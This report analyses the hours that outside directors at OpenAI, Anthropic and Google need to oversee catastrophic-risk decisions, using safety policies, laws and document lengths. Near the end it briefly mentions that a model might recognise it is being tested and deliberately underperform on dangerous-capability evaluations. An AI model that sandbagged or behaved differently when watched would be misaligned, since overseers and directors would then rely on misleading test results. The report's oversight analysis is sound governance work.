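# How much time outside directors need to oversee a frontier AI developer's catastrophic-risk decisions

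## What outside directors oversee at a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. All three have published policies for handling catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties, comparable large-scale damage or loss of human control. These policies and the laws that now accompany them set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic. Employees test the models and build the protections around them. The board of directors oversees the employees, but many of its members work elsewhere and have limited time to make sure the company is handling the risk properly.

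How many hours a year does that take, and do these directors have them? No published study appears to have done the whole calculation.

### Boards, managers and outside directors

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a company's board usually oversees the corporation and selects its leadership team, especially the chief executive, and that team hires and manages everyone else. Managers run the company, and directors oversee it by choosing the managers, checking their work and stepping in when it is not good enough.

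A model release shows roughly where management ends and oversight begins. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Directors oversee this management work by asking whether the staff ran the right tests, whether the results support the conclusion, and whether anyone inside the company disagrees. Because directors don't rerun the tests themselves, one person could conceivably do the job part-time. The division is not clean, though, because a director who distrusts a summary and checks the underlying results has started to repeat the managers' work, which takes more hours.

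A board's most drastic power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board used it on November 17, 2023, when it fired Altman and complained that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The complaint still bears on safety oversight, because outside directors know mainly what managers tell them and must read and ask questions to learn the rest.

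An outside director is a part-time board member who is not an employee of the company. Companies want outside directors partly for their distance from management, which they would soon lose if they drew a full salary and worked with the managers every day. Companies also want people who have run large organizations, and many of those people still do. In July 2026, for example, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, were joining both of OpenAI's boards.

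### OpenAI: two boards and a safety committee

OpenAI has two boards because it consists of two organisations. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint or remove each of its directors. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and many directors sit on both.

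At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is mainly responsible for overseeing catastrophic risk. It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its remit also covers the business. Company leaders brief it on major releases, which it can delay. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) named four members: Zico Kolter as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The committee therefore has five members if the earlier four have all stayed.

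Kolter and Christiano sit only on the foundation's board and attend the business's board meetings as non-voting observers. This arrangement addresses a concern raised by Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". It also requires more time, because an observer who takes the role seriously attends a second set of meetings.

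The committee spends only part of its time on catastrophic risk. Kolter told O'Brien that it deals with the full range of safety and security questions, including chatbots' effects on people's mental health and the chance that an AI agent leaks data after reading a malicious web page. An estimate that covers only catastrophic risk is therefore lower than an SSC member's full workload.

### Anthropic: a board, a trust and an officer

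Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its board has seven seats. Shareholders fill three of them by general vote, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a special share (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body, fills the other four.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed who held the seats in early October. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are employees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also gives Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. Yasmin Razavi held a seat that investors filled before the listing, and the trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The seventh seat had stood empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Four of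 the six sitting directors were therefore outside directors. The gap also matters for control. Anthropic had announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's appointees a majority, but with Kreps gone they held three seats of six, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie.

The board's safety and risk committee had two members in late October, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The committee therefore loses half its capacity when one of them has a busy week.

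The LTBT's trustees elect directors but are not directors themselves, and they hold no financial stake in the company. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions and receive its Risk Reports, which periodically cover the overall risk of its models, so their reading load resembles a director's. As of October, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A fifth place has been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to take a job at Anthropic. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms.

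It is debatable how far the trust is a safety body. Anthropic's S-1 describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety, and argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The current membership gives his reading some support, since the four trustees come from global health, security policy, central banking and astrophysics. Their backgrounds suggest that they would need more time or help than a specialist to assess a Risk Report, though they are no reason to think the trustees would judge it badly.

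Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses catastrophic risks and when it adds safeguards or holds a model back. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the post in October 2024. This is a management job, so the officer's hours don't count as outside directors' time. It is less clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required such decisions to go to the board.

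### Google DeepMind: a division of a much larger company

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside directors of its own. It is part of Google, which Alphabet owns, so Alphabet's outside directors oversee it, along with search, advertising, cloud computing and driverless cars. In 2025 Alphabet's board had no committee devoted to AI safety, and the full board and its Audit and Compliance Committee oversaw risk in general.

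In 2025 Google DeepMind described two specialised internal bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. Executives lead both councils, so their work counts as management rather than oversight by outside directors, however thorough it is. An estimate of directors' hours therefore fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google DeepMind, where the board has to find time for safety papers among the other business of one of the world's largest companies.

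### What else these people do

The occupations below are those of the specialised bodies' members. Bernanke's comes from Anthropic, and the rest come from OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, KSL and Kahn. The information for D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman dates from 2024.

| Member | Body | Other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | SSC | Directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University |
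| Adam D'Angelo | SSC | Chief executive of Quora |
| Paul Nakasone | SSC | Retired US Army general |
| Nicole Seligman | SSC | Former general counsel of Sony |
| Paul Christiano | SSC | Adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic safety and risk committee | Chief executive of Novartis |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic safety and risk committee | Former White House official |
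| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | LTBT | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | LTBT | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
| Ben Bernanke | LTBT | Fellow at the Brookings Institution |
| Chris Stubbs | LTBT | Professor at Harvard University |

Four of the eleven are chief executives, and two more hold senior university posts. Their expertise also varies. Kolter and Christiano are machine learning researchers and can probably read a technical appendix almost as fast as a specialist, but nobody should expect that of a retired general or a former general counsel.

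### What directors have to digest

Outside directors receive four kinds of material. The most frequent is probably a proposal to release a new model. The main public document about a release is the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its capability and safety tests. Directors may see a draft of the card or a shorter internal paper on the same tests.

Outside directors also oversee reports made under the safety framework, which cover the company's overall position rather than a single launch. The clearest example is Anthropic's Risk Report, due every three to six months.

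Both kinds of document include evaluation results, which directors sometimes also receive separately when a test turns up something unexpected. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. A safeguard makes harm less likely, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or security that keeps thieves from copying the model. Directors need to know about both, since a dangerous capability may be acceptable only if the safeguard is strong.

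Incident reviews are the least predictable. They cover what went wrong after a release or during testing, what the company did about it, and whether an earlier safety judgement still holds. OpenAI promised the SSC regular reports on monitoring after release, so some of this work continues even without a major incident.

### The parts of a time budget

The time a director spends on catastrophic risk includes reading, briefings, deliberation and incident work. Directors read the board pack, which is the set of papers they receive before a meeting, and any longer document behind it. Reading time depends heavily on depth. A summary reading covers only the executive summary, a core reading adds the chapters on catastrophic risk, and a full reading covers the whole document. In briefings, staff or outside experts present the evidence and answer questions. Deliberation is the directors' own discussion,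 up to the point where they reach a view. Incident work is whatever an accident, a security breach or a disputed release requires beyond the scheduled work.

Keeping up with the field is the easiest part of a director's work to leave out of a time estimate, because no meeting depends on it. Christiano's case for joining the SSC, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), shows why it should be included. He wrote that AI might fully automate AI research in anything from several months to several years, and that capabilities could then accelerate very fast. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. Other experts would choose different numbers. But if the dangers can change this much within one term of office, a director who studied the subject only on appointment would soon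 be asking outdated questions.

A review is one occasion on which directors read papers, hear a briefing and reach a view. The yearly time for reading, briefing and deliberation is therefore the hours per review multiplied by the number of reviews. Time for incident work depends on what incidents occur, and keeping up takes some time even in a year with no releases. The sum of these five parts is the hours needed, meaning the yearly time that the work requires of one director. Some inputs, such as the length of a system card, can be measured. Others, such as the share of the card that a conscientious director ought to read, are assumptions, and the total can be no more reliable than they are.

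We compare this with the hours available, meaning the time the same director can give to these reviews each year. That time is less than the director's total board time, because boards have other business. Anthropic's directors, for instance, oversee a company that has just gone public and, by Zinner's account, has roughly $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

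Comparing yearly totals can still miss the worst of the problem, because the work bunches up before releases. Suppose, for illustration, that a director can give catastrophic risk 100 hours a year, or about two a week. A release that takes 15 hours of reading and meetings fits easily into that year, but much less easily into the five working days before a launch, particularly if the director is also running a bank or a drug company and there is an incident review that week. The yearly total affects whether someone can hold the seat alongside another job, while the peak workload affects whether they read the evidence before the model is released, when a delay is still possible.

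## What company policies and laws put before directors

A director's yearly workload depends first on what managers must bring to the board. Safety frameworks and laws specify some of these matters and give directors three quite different roles. Directors *decide* when they can impose an outcome themselves, such as halting a release. They *approve* when managers cannot go ahead without their agreement. They *receive* when managers must send them a document or briefing but do not need a vote. For some important events, directors have no stated role.

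These classes affect how much time directors spend as well as how much power they have. A director who has to vote on a long report has a reason to read it closely, while one who gets it after the decision can skim it without breaking any rule.

### Anthropic: reports that arrive after the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic's policy page (2026), last updated on December 2, lists no later version.

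Under this policy, staff experts assess the risks and draft each Risk Report. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They don't have to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust until they have approved it, and they must then include their decision and the internal feedback. The feedback may be the most useful part for an outside director, since it can show where employees disagreed.

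On the three-to-six-month schedule, directors receive two to four Risk Reports a year. The first came out in February 2026 and the summer one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August, which is about the slowest pace the policy allows. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Directors see an unredacted version but, much like the public, depend largely on the company's own account.

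A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose risks anyway. It is hard to predict how often Anthropic will use this argument, but the company used similar reasoning when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued.

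The trigger also leaves room for judgement. A report must include extra material on competitors and benefits if the company relies even *partly* on the comparison and judges the industry's overall risk to be high. Directors vote only if the comparison plays a *major* role, and the policy does not specify who judges that. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would probably judge it first, and they would lose their sole authority over the report if they decided the role was major.

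Changes to the policy itself always need the board's approval, in consultation with the trust. In 2026 this was the busiest part of the job:

| Version | In force from | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | February 24 | Complete rewrite, introducing Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 29 | New powers and regular briefings for the trust |
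| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Revised threshold for automated AI research, and changes to the scope and redaction of Risk Reports |

If the same rule applied throughout, the board approved five versions in 134 days. That rate is a poor basis for extrapolation, because no new version followed in the next five months and Anthropic had issued only one or two a year before the rewrite (one in 2023, one in 2024 and two in 2025). The five versions also differed in how much they changed. Anthropic (2026) described the changes in version 3.1 as minor, whereas a director who took version 3.0 seriously had to compare two quite different approaches to safety.

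The board also receives several smaller items. Managers must update it every quarter on employees' reports of possible noncompliance with the policy, confirmed or not. If the company confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. At least one board member must be among the possible recipients of complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the trust also receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals. Anthropic set the first goals in February 2026 and revised the list in April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records another revision in October, so there were at least three versions that year.

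The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving the relevant development and deployment decisions, including model releases, and gives the board no vote on them. Anthropic must publish an "off-cycle" risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy requires the company to send Risk Reports to directors, but does not expressly require it to send them these analyses. It also does not specify who receives the outside review of the company's procedural compliance, which the company commissions roughly once a year. Managers may well share all of these papers with the board even though the policy does not oblige them to.

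The first version of Anthropic's policy gave directors a more technical duty, which was to approve evaluations in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. The change was a sensible way to save part-time directors' hours, but it also removed an occasion when they would have had to understand the tests.

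### The trust's growing role

The trust's formal workload has grown faster than the board's. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, while the board is only consulted. Managers must also brief the trust regularly on model training, evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. The policy sets no frequency for these briefings, but four a year would be a reasonable assumption.

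These powers became more important in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A company can meet this threshold if it observes or expects the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Concluding that it had met the threshold was probably Anthropic's most consequential safety determination of the year, and the policy gives neither the board nor the trust a stated part in making it.

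Anthropic's plan for this stage includes having at least one outside party review its Risk Reports, so the trust will probably have a reviewer to approve. A separate rule requires a full external review when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. Either the board or the trust can declare that a report meets the second condition, which makes this one of the few matters on which Anthropic's directors can impose an outcome.

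It is less clear whether the first condition holds. Anthropic based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Someone reading the rule literally could therefore argue that no current model is "highly capable".

The episode also shows how much can depend on a document that directors only receive. The public version of the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. A trustee or director who read only the executive summary could easily have missed how close the figure was to two.

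### OpenAI: a committee that can stop a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership make the initial decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group first reviews two reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. Under the framework, the SSC can also ask for information, and the board can reverse a decision.

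The SSC's stronger powers come from the 20 concessions OpenAI made in October 2025 in return for permission to restructure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. California recorded them in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes the main terms in its September update. Directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. The SSC oversees and reviews safety practices in developing and deploying models, and it can require further safeguards or halt a release.

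The SSC has used this authority. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed a model. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's reviews are more than a formality. He gave no dates, so we can't calculate a yearly rate, but his account suggests that the committee may have to review more than one set of papers for a single release.

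It is unclear how many decisions fall within the committee's authority. The agreements give it the right to approve "safety and security" actions, but OpenAI has not published its interpretation of that phrase or the board resolution that defines the committee's powers. The phrase could cover only releases, or it could also cover decisions about training, which have become more important. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing because its Astra model was approaching the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, at which safeguards must be in place during development as well as at release. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. If the SSC reviewed both the pause and the restart, it had at least two extra reviews for one model before any proposal to release it.

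Not For Private Gain also points out that the *Preparedness Framework* had not changed since April 2025, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework without changing it, so this does not prove that it broke the promise. But the framework was out of date, because it did not mention the SSC's power under the agreements to require safeguards or explain that OpenAI now had two boards. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would update the framework, which would give the SSC at least one substantial policy document to consider.

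OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's law and the EU code of practice. It defines severe harm partly by numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its passages on accepting risk and handling incidents mention the Safety Advisory Group, outside experts and response teams, but not directors. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) presented it as a public account of legal compliance and said the older framework remained the foundation. A director who wants to know which promises carry legal penalties has to read both.

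Anthropic deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, which its Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the board to approve.

No public source gives the number of releases the SSC reviews. The closest substitute here is a count of launches. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists six for which OpenAI published safety findings, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Six launches in about nine and a half months is a rate of between six and eight a year, depending on whether one counts the launches or the gaps between them. The committee may not have reviewed all six, and the rate may well have risen since. A range of six to twelve reviews a year, with eight as the central figure, seems a reasonable assumption.

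### Google: no duty for Alphabet's directors

Google's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the main decisions to the company's internal governance bodies. Under the February 2025 version, several of these bodies, including the two Google DeepMind councils of executives, would approve a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Under the September 2025 version, Google may deploy a model that has reached a critical capability level only after the appropriate governance function finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

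Neither version of the framework gives Alphabet's outside directors anything to decide or approve, or requires that they review or receive anything. They still have a general duty to oversee risk, and a chief executive would be reckless to keep a serious warning from them. But how many hours they spend, if any, depends on what they or managers put on the agenda.

### How the other developers compare

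*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Only three of the 12 developers had a board-level risk committee overseeing catastrophic-risk decisions.

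The last finding fits Google's framework, and it suggests that most developers have not told their directors in writing what to review. It is weaker evidence about what boards do, because the researchers scored written frameworks, which can leave out powers and committees that boards have. For example, OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general give the SSC the power to halt a release, but as of September 2026 the *Preparedness Framework* still did not reflect that power. Anthropic's current policy does not mention the board's safety and risk committee.

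Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic has replaced its December 2025 policy with one that gives the trust more to do. The new policy also turns some earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI has added its compliance framework. A new assessment could easily raise or lower either company's overall score, and more duties for directors would not necessarily raise it.

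### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to share the reports, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anyone accused in a report cannot see it. Reviewing the reports is a small task for directors, and at Anthropic it can probably be part of the quarterly noncompliance update rather than a separate item.

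The provision fits OpenAI's structure less well. Read literally, it covers directors of the company that develops the models, and Kolter and Christiano are only observers on that company's board. The law therefore does not clearly guarantee that employees' warnings reach two of the people most responsible for safety. OpenAI can easily solve this by sending them the same papers the directors receive.

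The rest of SB 53 sets deadlines for the company. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, review its framework at least once a year, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Managers can do all of this without a board vote. But a board that wants to comment on an incident report before it goes to the state must meet within the same 15 days.

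New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours from January 1, 2027. That leaves hardly any time to convene a committee whose members have other jobs, or to finish an investigation for them to read. Directors will probably hear about an incident while managers are writing the report, and review it in full later. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The company has to arrange the audit, but a careful board would want to discuss the findings, so it makes sense to allow for one more review a year from then on.

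The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to giving the board an ongoing role. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks to a supervisory body, such as a board committee. They must also ensure that this body receives assurance that the safeguards are adequate. These requirements strengthen the case for having a committee, but the code does not specify a number of meetings or reports, so it does not determine how much time the committee's members need.

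Its deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies must also assess their frameworks every year and give regulators a report on each new model, with updates at least every six months for their most capable ones.

### Reviews in a year

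Some of these duties take more time than others. A Risk Report, a policy change or a major release requires directors to read papers, hear from staff and reach a view, so each counts as a review. A quarterly noncompliance update or a new version of the Roadmap is more like a short item in a regular meeting. This distinction is an assumption and will not always hold. For example, a noncompliance update that revealed a cover-up would take far longer than a minor policy change.

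By this count, Anthropic's policy gave its directors seven reviews in 2026, of two Risk Reports and five policy versions. They also had about seven short items, made up of four noncompliance updates and three versions of the Roadmap. A plausible year could bring them three to nine reviews. A member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has about eight reviews a year (range six to twelve), plus regular reports on monitoring after release, which may come quarterly.

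Anthropic's figure is the better documented of the two, but it is also more likely to understate the work because it leaves out every model release. A director who chose to review the evidence before each major launch would have to add that time.

In the table, a Risk Report that needs approval also appears among the reports received, so adding the two figures would count it twice. The entries marked "assumed" have no direct source.

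| Body | Decide | Approve | Receive | No stated role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's board | None scheduled; can rule on the redactions in each Risk Report | 5 policy versions in 2026 (1–2 a year before); 0–4 Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with rivals | 2–4 Risk Reports; 4 noncompliance updates; about 3 Roadmap versions | Model releases, off-cycle analyses, threshold determinations |
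| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None scheduled; can rule on redactions and demand an external review | 0–4 selections of external reviewers; 0–4 Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with rivals | 2–4 Risk Reports; 5 policy consultations in 2026; about 3 Roadmap versions; 4 briefings (assumed) | Model releases, off-cycle analyses, threshold determinations |
| OpenAI's SSC | 6–12 major releases (assumed) | Unknown, because OpenAI has not published the scope of the approval right | 4 monitoring reports (assumed); 0–1 framework revisions (assumed) | Possibly training and internal testing, depending on that scope |
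| Alphabet's outside directors | 0 | 0 | 0–4 sets of employee reports under SB 53, depending on which Google company counts as the developer | All decisions under the Frontier Safety Framework |

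## How much there is to read in a year

The time a review takes depends partly on the length of the papers, and no frontier AI developer is known to publish its board pack. Published safety documents are the best substitute, but managers may condense a 300-page system card into ten slides for directors, or send them more than the public sees. Anthropic's published August Risk Report is redacted, and in February the company called its published report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 the "external-facing version".

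Anthropic is the main example here because its system cards are unusually long and it publishes several other kinds of safety document. The count covers December 1, 2025 to November 30, 2026.

### Thirteen system cards

Anthropic published at least 13 system cards in those twelve months. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are its large, medium and small models. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of a single, more capable model and share a system card. Fable has extra safeguards for general release, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

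| System card | Date (2026) | Pages | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 212 | 51,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17 | 145 (assumed) | 35,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | 245 | 63,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 232 | 56,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 230 (assumed) | 56,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | 319 | 76,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 145 | 33,000 |
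| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 230 (assumed) | 56,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 210 | 51,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 230 (assumed) | 56,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 145 (assumed) | 35,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 145 (assumed) | 35,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 230 (assumed) | 56,000 |
| Total | | about 2,700 | about 660,000 |

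Six of the page counts have a source. The blog post *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 pages, All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 232, and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* gives 319. For the other three, the table uses the page where the last entry in the contents list begins, so the true counts may be a few pages higher.

The word counts start from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without the contents list and page breaks, its text has 516,834 characters. A hand-counted sample of 194 words averaged about 6.8 characters per word, including spaces and punctuation, which implies about 76,000 words in the full text. An estimate from a sample that small could easily be off by 5 to 10%.

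The text extracted from the PDF, which also includes page numbers, web addresses and the contents list, has 581,715 characters, or about 7.65 per word. Dividing by that ratio gives the word counts for Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Mythos Preview (482,093 characters), for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (391,645), and for Sonnet 5 (248,777). These four cards average about 242 words a page, and the remaining word counts are page counts multiplied by that average.

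Half of the total comes from seven cards whose lengths are assumed. The smaller models' cards are assumed to be as long as Sonnet 5's, and the larger models' cards as long as the average of the four measured cards. If all seven are a fifth shorter than assumed, the total falls to about 600,000 words. If the four larger models' cards are all as long as the Fable 5 card, it rises to about 740,000.

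The cards also arrive unevenly. Anthropic published the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 nine days apart in April, and together they run to 477 pages. Three more appeared in September.

### Risk Reports, policies and outside reviews

Anthropic published at least 14 other documents that bear on catastrophic risk. Besides the two Risk Reports, there were two shorter reports that each covered a single model. The February report covered Opus 4.6, and the April report was a supplementary update on alignment risk that accompanied Mythos Preview. In March the company posted a revised policy on how employees can report noncompliance. METR's assessment of how far AI has accelerated Anthropic's own research came out on November 5. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) covers the release that followed a few days later.

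All the lengths in this table are assumptions. They are based on 350 words a page, more than the average for system cards, because these documents probably have fewer charts.

| Document | Number | Pages each | Words in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Reports | 2 | 100 | 70,000 |
| Risk reports on a single model | 2 | 50 | 35,000 |
| Versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy | 5 | 35 | 61,000 |
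| Versions of the Frontier Safety Roadmap | 3 | 10 | 11,000 |
| Noncompliance reporting policy | 1 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Published external review | 1 | 40 | 14,000 |
| Total | 14 | | about 195,000 |

This total could be wrong by a factor of two, but the system cards would still account for most of the reading. Together the 27 documents come to roughly 3,300 pages and 850,000 words, somewhat longer than the King James Bible.

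A sensible director would not read all of that, and Anthropic's policy does not require it. Directors are entitled to Risk Reports, policy changes and Roadmaps, but managers do not have to send them system cards. Directors can also read less of the policy itself, because Anthropic published a redline, which marks the changes, with versions 3.1 to 3.3. If a director reads version 3.0 in full, about five changed pages in each of the four later versions, both Risk Reports and all three Roadmaps, the total is about 285 pages, or 100,000 words, at the assumed lengths.

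The Risk Reports and the system cards depend on each other. Anthropic explains in the Sonnet 5 card that a system card shows how one new model changes the assessment in the latest Risk Report. The cards also leave some of the reasoning to that report. In the June card, for example, Anthropic judged the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be low but not negligible, "for reasons discussed in our most recent Risk Report". A director who reads only the card therefore misses part of the argument, while the Risk Report alone may be five months out of date on the models.

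### Summary, core and full reading

The contents list of the long June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a director needs to read only a small part of the card to follow its main conclusions on catastrophic risk.

| Part of the card | Pages | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive summary | 2 | 1% |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment risk | 42 | 13% |
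| Cyberattack capabilities and safeguards | 12 | 4% |
| Alignment assessment | 119 | 37% |
| Performance on general benchmarks | 56 | 18% |
| Model welfare | 34 | 11% |
| Everyday safeguards and the safety of AI agents | 29 | 9% |
| Front matter, contents, introduction and appendix | 25 | 8% |

A summary reading covers two pages, or about 850 words. A core reading adds the policy evaluations and the cyber chapter, for a total of 56 pages (18% of the card), or about 13,000 words at the card's average density. A full reading covers all 319 pages, including the model's benchmark scores and interviews with the model about its own circumstances.

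The core pages include two points, missing from the summary, that a director would want to know when deciding whether the company's security was good enough. In the summary, Anthropic stated that its judgement on novel biological weapons was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the core pages, it added that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at those capabilities, for instance by stealing the model, and that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

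The hardest choice is whether to include the whole alignment assessment, the longest chapter in the card, in the core. The central definition here is narrower, because the chapter also covers matters such as the model's character traits and factual accuracy, and the policy evaluations already include a five-page update on alignment risk. But loss of human control is a catastrophic risk, so there is a good case for including the whole chapter. That wider core, the upper bound here, would be 175 pages, or 55% of the card.

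A director with time for one more part should probably choose the 36 pages on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. They cover how well the model can recognise that it is being tested and whether it could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. If either problem is serious, the results in the core pages are less reassuring than they look.

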